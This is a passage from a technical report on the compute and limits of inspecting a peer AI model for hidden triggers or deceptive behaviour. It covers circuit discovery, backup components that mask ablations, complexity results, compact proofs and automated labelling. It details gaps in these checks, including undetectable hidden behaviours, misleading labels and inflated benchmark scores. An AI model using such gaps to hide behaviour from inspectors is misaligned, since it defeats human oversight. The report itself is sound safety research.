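B alone is as good a minimal circuit as A alone, and no test of faithfulness can distinguish them. Ablating one component at a time in the full model shows that neither is the whole circuit. If A were the whole circuit, ablating it would change the output to 0 whenever X is 1, but the output doesn't change. The same is true for B, so only the circuit with both components correctly predicts the results of these ablations.

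### How many runs each procedure takes

Exact ablation or patching takes one forward pass per component for every prompt. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, which took 97 minutes in total on their slowest task.

Many researchers test edges instead, where an edge is a connection through which one attention head or MLP reads the output of another. ACDC, an automated search from 2023, tries removing each edge and leaves it out if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The number of steps is proportional to the number of edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counted over 79,000 edges in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counted 3.88 million in Code Llama-13B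 and reported that ACDC could not handle models with billions of parameters or more than a few hundred examples. The same counting method gives about 600 million edges for the reference model.

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by using the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a very small change in each component. If h is a component's value on the original prompt and h′ its value on the altered one, the estimated effect of patching it is

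(h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Edge attribution patching applies the same method to edges, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

The formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, so if a small change does nothing but a large one matters, the estimate is wrongly close to zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Mueller and colleagues used five points. One version moves the input from one prompt to the other and takes five steps in total. Another moves the activations of each layer separately and takes five steps per layer.

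Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning method gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its original and patched values. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible to zero while keeping the output the same. Such methods usually need a new training run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing a random circuit size at every training step, so one training run ranks all components. Training separately for each size took about 50 times as much compute.

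Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and co-authors proposed in 2022, tests an explanation instead of searching for one. The explanation must state what information each component carries. The analyst then replaces each component's activation with its activation on a different prompt where that information is the same. For example, if the Texas latents carry only the name of the state, their values from a prompt about Houston should work as well as those from the prompt about Dallas. Since the replacements come from different prompts, a test takes roughly one run per component in the explanation, and more if components feed into several others.

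The table applies these counts to the reference model and a 100-token prompt. Each forward or backward pass counts as one run and takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

| Procedure | Runs | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of all active latents | 3 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Integrated gradients on the input, 5 steps | about 10 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Integrated gradients on each layer, 5 steps | about 1,000 | 2 × 10^17 |
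| Causal scrubbing of a 1,000-latent explanation | about 1,000 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Learning a mask over latents in 5,000 steps | about 15,000 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Exact ablation of 5 × 10^5 active latents | 5 × 10^5 | 10^20 |
| ACDC over 6 × 10^8 edges | 6 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

None of these methods takes much compute for a peer on a single prompt. Even ACDC takes only 0.025 per cent of the training compute, though the cluster can't run all its steps in parallel because each decision depends on earlier ones. Exact ablation takes as much compute as tracing a full attribution graph, so a million prompts would again bring the cost ratio to 0.2.

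### How accurate the faster methods are

In a few case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues ablated every active latent in the middle layer, one at a time, and compared the true effects with estimates from the gradient. The correlation was 0.8. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, eight of the ten latents with the highest estimates were among the ten with the largest true effects. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were in that group, and the latent for California ranked 97th by activation.

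Attribution is therefore a much better filter than activation strength, and Templeton and colleagues often used it to choose which latents to ablate. However, they called the Bryant prompt a somewhat cherry-picked example. Attribution is also most likely to miss latents whose effects are strongly nonlinear, and a hidden behaviour that switches on abruptly could depend on them.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark covers more methods but smaller models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. Its tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, they measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the input did best overall. For Llama, its distance was 0.01 on the Mary and John sentences and 0.22 on the harder science questions. Random circuits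 had a distance of 0.74 on both. Patching edges exactly was too slow for all but the two smallest models.

Exact patching wasn't always the most accurate method. On one benchmark model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81 per cent of the time. Exact patching did so only 28 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. They suggest this was because they had used fewer examples, given the long running time, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when several edges are patched at once.

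They also tested whether SAE latents are good units for interventions. In Gemma 2, they looked for the part of an activation that holds the position of the right answer to a science question. At the best layer, swapping SAE latents changed the answer as predicted 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for swapping the activation's raw dimensions and 88 per cent for swapping directions trained for the purpose. An inspector who tests only latents may therefore predict the effects of interventions less accurately than one who uses raw dimensions or trained directions.

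#### Newer scores and what they reward

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. One team improved its results by averaging the scores from several methods. Another did so by discarding edges whose effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method led the benchmark's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes. A value of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does, so they give an inspector a wrong description of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise the score for rewarding this overshoot. On a measure that penalises overshoot and has a maximum of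 12 over the twelve combinations of model and task, their own circuits scored 9.1, and the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released scored 1.0.

The way an analyst runs a circuit can also inflate its score. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in a circuit, instead of only the chosen edges, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares discovery methods on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2, for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. Three versions of edge attribution patching took 1 to 2.5 minutes each. All three resulting circuits scored perfectly in a patching test, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 in a test that zeroed everything outside the circuit. The circuits included 60 to 67 per cent of the attention heads in the hand-derived circuit.

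There is no sure way to check whether a circuit found in a real language model is correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method produces unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, so its benchmark uses models built around known circuits.

The largest model in these studies with a published size is Code Llama-13B, which has about a 77th of the reference model's parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that matched the full model's performance on true-or-false logic expressions with 0.04 per cent of the model's edges. That is still about 1,500 edges, and they could interpret only parts of the circuit.

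### Backups and other interactions

Single ablations can wrongly rank components by importance when the components back each other up. In GPT-2, some attention heads called name movers copy a name such as "Mary" to the output. If the analyst ablates them, backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.14 from patching the name movers and 0.74 from patching the backups, so the backups seemed more important. When they also held later components at their original values, which stopped those components from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

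This self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that has been removed, is known as the Hydra effect. Components can also interact the other way, with two having a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. An inspector who wants to know whether removing a mechanism would make a peer model safe also has to find any backups for it.

The obvious solution is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The reference model's 5 × 10^5 active latents on the 100-token prompt form 1.25 × 10^11 pairs, and testing them all costs

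1.25 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^14 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about 5 per cent of the training compute, or a week on the cluster, for one short prompt. Twenty such prompts would take slightly more compute than training the model. Testing all 2 × 10^16 triples would take as much compute as nearly 9,000 training runs.

Testing every subset is possible only for a handful of components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes such a test on the 14 most influential attention heads of GPT-2. These heads have 2^14 = 16,384 subsets, so testing each one on 2,048 pairs of prompts takes about 34 million patched runs. Each additional head doubles the number of runs, and GPT-2 has 144 heads.

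Even a test of every pair would miss some backups, because it includes only latents active on the original prompt. GPT-2's backup heads became active only after researchers ablated the main ones. An analyst can look for such backups by running the dictionaries again after each single ablation and noting which latents have become active. With 10^7 latents per layer, this increases the compute needed for the single ablations about thirtyfold, to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, still far less than testing all pairs would take.

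#### Ablating groups and random sets

Grouping similar latents reduces the number of tests. Sorting the 500,000 latents into 1,000 groups gives about 500,000 pairs of groups, so testing every pair takes the same 10^20 FLOP as ablating each latent singly. The analyst then looks inside only the groups that interact. But latents with opposite effects could end up in the same group and cancel each other out.

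The analyst can also ablate random sets of latents. A set of 100 latents contains 4,950 pairs, all tested in a single run. After about 7.5 × 10^8 random sets, every pair has almost certainly appeared together in at least one. This takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 170th of the compute needed to test the pairs separately. When a set changes the output, the analyst splits it to find the latents responsible. The method works only if most sets leave the output almost unchanged, so the analyst should first set aside the latents that have a large effect when ablated alone. Redundant pairs like A and B in the small example stay in the test because ablating either one alone has little effect.

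Random sets can also give a score for each component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the average effect of sets that contain the component with the average effect of sets of the same size that don't. This takes too many runs for large models, so they developed a method that learns which sets have large effects, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. The compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of single heads. On smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

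The gain in accuracy was modest. On a measure of how much removing the circuit damaged the behaviour, the method's standard settings scored 0.65 over fifteen combinations of model and task, compared with 0.64 for exact patching of single heads. The method did better on Llama, the largest model. Holding later components fixed had corrected the ranking of the name movers, but it lowered the scores on both GPT-2 and Llama when the researchers applied it to all eligible components. They tested only attention heads, and it is unclear how well the method would work with hundreds of thousands of latents.

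### When several circuits pass the same tests

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 had perfect accuracy.

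The researchers then took two candidate algorithms, one that computes "A or B, but not both" and one that computes "A without B, or B without A". They searched the network for neurons whose values matched the steps of each algorithm under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so these tests couldn't establish which algorithm the network used or where.

Larger models also seem to have more than one circuit that can explain the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some must produce nearly identical outputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuit a method finds. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds that alternative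 circuits are common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones.

Circuits that differ in structure may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using sets of common and rare tokens. Each circuit looked specialised to its token set, but edges found with one set also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most of the sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to follow two different rules, so the tests weren't simply too weak to find one. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so an analyst has to check whether they are in each case.

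Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let someone control it. This fits an inspector's needs fairly well. If two algorithms for XOR always give the same answer, the inspector needs to know which one a peer uses only when planning to intervene. Knowing this matters then because a circuit description that leaves out a backup leads the inspector to predict the wrong result of removing the circuit.

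A circuit that correctly predicts the model's behaviour on one kind of input may not do so on another. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each number had, and ranked the importance of Gemma 2's edges for each type. The rankings fell into roughly five groups, and sums with a longer first number were in different groups from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A circuit tested only on sums with a longer first number might therefore predict the model's behaviour badly on other sums.

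An inspector who has several candidate circuits can run them on the same prompts and, where they disagree, check the model's output to see which are wrong. Running ten circuits on a million 100-token prompts takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. The circuits that match the model on these prompts may still disagree on others that the inspector never tries.

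## Proving that an explanation holds for every input

The most direct way to prove that an explanation holds for every input is to run the model on all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 prompts of two tokens. Running the reference model on all of these takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 17 minutes on the hypothetical cluster. The 10^15 prompts of three tokens take 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 12 times the training compute. There are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, which would take as much compute as about 4 × 10^36 training runs.

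For anything longer than two tokens, the inspector therefore has to reason from the weights.

### Which circuit questions are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, restated questions about circuits as formal problems and worked out how the effort of solving them grows with the size of the network. They studied MLPs and treated a circuit C as a set of neurons in a network M. One problem gives the analyst an input x and a number u, and asks whether some circuit of at most u neurons satisfies

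C(x) = M(x).

This is a local question, because it concerns only the inputs supplied. The global version requires the equation to hold for every possible x.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The local circuit question is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but n neurons form 2^n possible circuits, and every known method sometimes has to search a large share of them.

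The global question is harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on every input. Questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …" belong to a class called Σp2, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global question is Σp2-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in that class. An analyst can efficiently translate the local question into satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues concluded that the global question cannot be efficiently translated in this way.

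The table gives their results for the main questions. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for that class and belongs to it. The class coNP contains the complements of NP problems, so a "no" answer has a counterexample that is easy to check. #P covers counting problems.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that reproduces the output by itself? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
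| Is there a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that produces the output when patched in? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the ablation of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many small sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
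| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Can the analyst find a quasi-minimal circuit? | Polynomial time | Open |

#### Shallow networks and approximate answers

Exponential running time can be manageable if the exponent depends only on something small. If a method took 2^k × n steps for a network with k layers and n neurons, it would work well on shallow networks. A problem is fixed-parameter intractable for a given quantity if, under standard assumptions, no method can confine the exponential growth to that quantity. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the small-circuit question is intractable in this sense for many quantities, including the number of layers, the number of inputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit. Shallow networks don't help because a few layers can still hold many neurons, and the number of possible circuits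 depends on the total number of neurons. They also proved that a related question, which parts of an input are enough to fix the output, is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

They found one useful exception. It is feasible to test whether an output survives every ablation within a given group if the group is small. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which the hypothetical cluster could test on a 100-token prompt in about five seconds.

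Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also intractable in all five senses of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the analyst chooses. Allowing random choices or a small share of wrong answers doesn't help.

#### Quasi-minimal circuits

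A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output on the given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. The analyst can find one by putting the neurons in any order and removing more and more of them from the front. The full network works and the empty one fails, so at some point removing one more neuron must make a working circuit fail. A binary search over the reference model's 12 million MLP neurons finds such a point in about 24 tests, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP for a 100-token prompt.

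A search for a quasi-minimal circuit finds a circuit that works by itself on one input, and identifies one neuron whose removal will certainly break it. The circuit may also contain millions of neurons that do nothing useful, and it is not guaranteed to work on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that automated searches such as ACDC are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits these searches find often look right on the test data and fail elsewhere.

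### Whether the worst case applies to trained networks

These results apply to the hardest networks of each size, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but solvers handle many practical cases well. Trained networks might have regularities that make their circuits easy to find, in which case the theorems would be of little use for estimating the compute an inspector needs.

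Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could in principle have structure that makes them easier to analyse. But they argue that so little is known about this structure that it makes sense to ask first what analysts can solve without assuming any. They also say that the evidence so far is against helpful structure, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with one another. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because immature methods would fail in the same way on an easy problem. Their stronger point is that even if helpful structure exists, someone has to describe it before an algorithm can use it to give a guarantee.

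*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the removal of inputs, not circuits, and proves that checking even one removal is coNP-complete in general. Its example is a classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to keep every prediction the same, but over all 4.3 billion possible images, the classifier needed 15. The classifier was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so Simas could establish the larger figure by comparing the boxes instead of running every image. A language model's weights don't come with such a list of boxes.

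The worst case also matters more to an inspector than to most analysts, because whoever trained the peer model may have wanted it to be hard to analyse. In theory, a model can contain hidden behaviours that no efficient inspector could detect.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can make a proof about its performance much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Each model took four integers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

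Each proof has two parts. A program computes a number b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any weights at all,

b ≤ average accuracy over all inputs.

The proof takes roughly as much compute as running the program. An explanation reduces that compute by letting the program skip cases. In these models, the attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that was one less, then copied whatever it attended to.

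| Proof | Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force over all sequences | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Only sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Parts of the model bounded separately | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of the direct path from the last number to the output | 2.1 × 10^6 | 0.0003% |

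The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy takes about four million times less compute than brute force. It relies on a theorem that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

To use even less compute, Gross and colleagues bounded parts of the model separately. Suppose a margin is the sum of f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the proof needs its smallest value. Then

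min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z),

and the right-hand side never has to consider x, y and z together. But the two minima may occur at different values of y, which makes the bound too pessimistic. If g depends mostly on y, the analyst can move its average over z into the first term, so that both large terms use the same y. This correction raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent at about the same cost.

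#### Why unexplained remainders spoil the bound

A proof has to assume that the unexplained part of a model takes whatever values would do the most damage, so it can't just ablate or patch that part. Gross and colleagues found that the matrix controlling attention was almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the whole matrix by this pattern caused only a small error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that multiply together to form it, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

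More layers make this worse. If each layer could enlarge an incoming error by up to 10 per cent, an error could grow nearly 14,000-fold over 100 layers. In the real model the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof that relies on this must include an explanation of why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. A proof about the reference model that relied on dictionaries would start with a large remainder in every layer, since published dictionaries for large models commonly leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained.

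The growth in compute with vocabulary and prompt length is less of a problem. The compute for the 95.3 per cent proof grows as v³k², where v is the size of the vocabulary and k is the length of the sequence. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, v³k² is 10^19, which would take the cluster less than a second if the constant factors are small. But the argument depends on the model having one attention head and no MLPs. The reference model has 20,000 heads and 120 million times as many weights as the models in the experiment.

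#### What an accuracy bound would tell an inspector

A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a single sequence is enough for a hidden trigger. To rule out a trigger, the inspector would have to prove that the rate of a forbidden output is exactly zero, so a bound even slightly above zero would not be enough. The inspector would also need a formal definition of the forbidden output, which is easy to write for a particular string of tokens and very hard for something like deception.

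*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proof method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. A false explanation can only weaken the bound, as long as the argument behind the program is sound. The peer could therefore supply the explanation, and the inspector could check it without trusting the peer.

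### Circuits with provable guarantees

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a leading verifier to find circuits in small image classifiers. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, fed both the same image, and had the verifier bound the difference between their outputs for all images within a small distance of a chosen one. They removed one component at a time and kept each removal only if the verifier could still prove that the difference stayed below a set tolerance.

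They compared this with the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. The components were neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Time with sampling | Time with proofs | Circuit size, sampling / proofs | Circuits from sampling that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |
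| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits found with proofs held across the region of inputs, because the proofs guarantee this. They were only slightly larger than circuits found without proofs, but took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against every replacement value that the rest of the network could produce from a region of inputs, which took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by setting other components to zero or to their average value passed the same test.

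A search that removes components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose a circuit has one component that computes x₂ and two that each compute x₁, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, because the output equals x₂ either way. The search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues proved that this condition holds when the certificate covers a wide enough range of replacement values.

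The search queries the verifier once for every component, or 12 million times for the MLP neurons of the reference model. Repeating the search until no single component can be removed may take a number of queries proportional to the square of the number of components, about 10^14. The compute for each query also rises steeply with the size of the network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect their method to improve as verifiers do.

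Even a verifier that could handle the reference model would prove something narrower than an inspector wants, because its guarantee would cover only small regions around chosen inputs. A small region around an image can contain countless slight variations of it, but one around the vectors for a text prompt may contain no other prompt that a user could type.

### Estimating rare behaviour without a proof

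Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with assumptions about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works mainly on this approach. It aims to estimate how often a model behaves in a given way by reasoning from the weights, without running the model on samples.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding a catastrophe by sampling takes about 10^18 runs. With 100-token prompts on the reference model, that is 400,000 times the training compute. Estimating the chance of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total, which the cluster could do in 15 seconds.

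The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger makes all three true at once, the real chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof would have to allow for this, whereas a heuristic estimate treats the conditions as independent until the connection is included in an explanation.

#### Results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports ARC's most developed result. The method estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. It starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order statistics, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell shape. At each nonlinear step it uses only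 the first terms of a series. Tracking statistics up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network.

To estimate the average output of a network n neurons wide with a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² for sufficiently small ε. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and large widths. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were around 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count FLOP, and ARC's unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

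The gain was largest for rare events. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30 per cent. Sampling with that much compute would usually find no examples. Finding none in n samples only rules out probabilities above about 3/n, and these estimates are well below that limit.

#### Trained networks

The networks in these tests had about 330,000 weights, a three-millionth as many as the reference model. The randomness of those weights is a bigger limitation than their number. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method keeps the simplest departures from a bell shape and drops the rest. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the method has no way to identify which ones to keep. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small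 network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because its weights were no longer random. ARC has also reported substantial progress, though not a full solution, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

ARC's plan for trained networks is to build an explanation during training, updating it at every step as the weights change. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimating program has to use it. ARC conjectures that finding it would take about as much compute as training, up to a constant factor. The ratio of analysis compute to training compute would then be around 1, far below the ratio for a large enough dictionary. But nobody has proved this conjecture, and an inspector who receives only the finished weights could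 not build the explanation this way.

The inspector could ask the peer's developer for the explanation, but would then have to trust it, because ARC's proposal doesn't require the estimating program to check the claims in the explanation. Adding that requirement would multiply the running time by the number of weights. For the reference model, an estimate that would otherwise take as much compute as 10,000 runs on 100-token prompts would need about 4,000 times the training compute. ARC doesn't expect the version with this requirement to be feasible.

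Opinions differ on whether the plan can work. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that any method must decide where in a model to direct its limited effort, and that nobody knows how. A later reply says that the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need such a step. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". ARC says it is far from being able to train frontier models with these estimates.

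### What faster hardware can buy

Machine speed and many copies help an inspector very little when the compute needed grows exponentially, even though they allow more arithmetic per day than any human team could do. For example, an exact proof might have to examine both cases, on and off, for every neuron whose state can't be determined in advance. With n such neurons, there are up to 2^n cases. If each case took a single FLOP, the compute used to train the reference model would be enough to check every case for 88 neurons.

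| Increase in speed | Unsettled neurons covered |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| 15 times (a site the size of Colossus 2) | 92 |
| 1,000 times | 98 |
| 1 million times | 108 |
| 1 billion times | 118 |

Each additional neuron doubles the compute needed, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds only about ten neurons to what can be checked. The reference model has 12 million MLP neurons for every token. If available compute doubles every 5.2 months, as Epoch AI reports for training runs, the number of neurons that can be checked grows by one with each doubling and would take nearly 400 years to reach 1,000. Testing every prompt is no more practical, because each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by 100,000. Even a machine a thousand times faster couldn't test all the prompts that are one token longer.

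Faster computing helps much more when the compute needed grows as a power of the problem's size. With a thousand times the compute, a proof that needs compute proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size can handle a vocabulary ten times as large. An estimate that needs compute proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε becomes about 32 times as accurate.

For exponential problems, a better argument helps far more than a faster machine. Each neuron whose state an argument settles in advance can halve the remaining work, so settling 1,000 of them could reduce the work by a factor of about 10^301. Gross and colleagues saved work in a similar way, by using an explanation to rule out cases. Their explanation was a complete description of an algorithm simple enough to state in one sentence.

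## Machine labour, parallel work and elapsed time

FLOP counts leave out the work of understanding the results. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarises the studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, a million graphs would take one researcher about 1,500 years of full-time work. The reference model's dictionaries hold 10^10 latents, 10^8 for each of its 100 layers, and labelling them at five minutes each would take one researcher more than 400,000 years.

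A complete analysis is therefore possible only if machines do the reading. Machines are fast and many can work at once, which helps with most of the analysis, but some steps have to happen in order, and extra copies can't shorten those.

### How automated labelling works

Automated labelling needs an explainer and a scorer, both language models. The explainer receives passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. The scorer receives only the description and predicts where the latent will be active in other text. If the predictions are good, the description is probably a fair account of when the latent is active.

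In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. They compared several ways of scoring the descriptions. In simulation, the older method, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. In detection, the scorer only picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in each passage are the right ones.

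Detection and fuzzing use at most a fifth as many tokens as simulation, and their scores agree with human ratings about as well. Across 81 descriptions, human ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Labels have improved a good deal since the first large attempt. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were probably part of the problem, since Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored much higher than neurons. In their study, descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as good as a person's. McDougall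 and colleagues found that rare latents in a small Gemma 3 model were slightly easier to describe than common ones, which is encouraging because an inspector mostly needs the rare ones.

#### What the scores miss

A description depends on which passages the explainer receives. Paulo and colleagues found that passages with the strongest activity led to precise descriptions that failed on weaker activity, while passages from the whole range of activity sometimes led to descriptions too vague to be useful.

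Scores can also be too high. EleutherAI, the research group behind this labelling software, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it gets a high score because few random passages contain the word and the scorer correctly rejects nearly all of them. The analyst has to include passages that nearly fit to expose the mistake. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences to match its own descriptions, a significant fraction failed to activate the latent described. An inspector could similarly accept "deception" as the label for a latent specific to deceiving users, or miss the danger entirely if the label said "persuasive writing".

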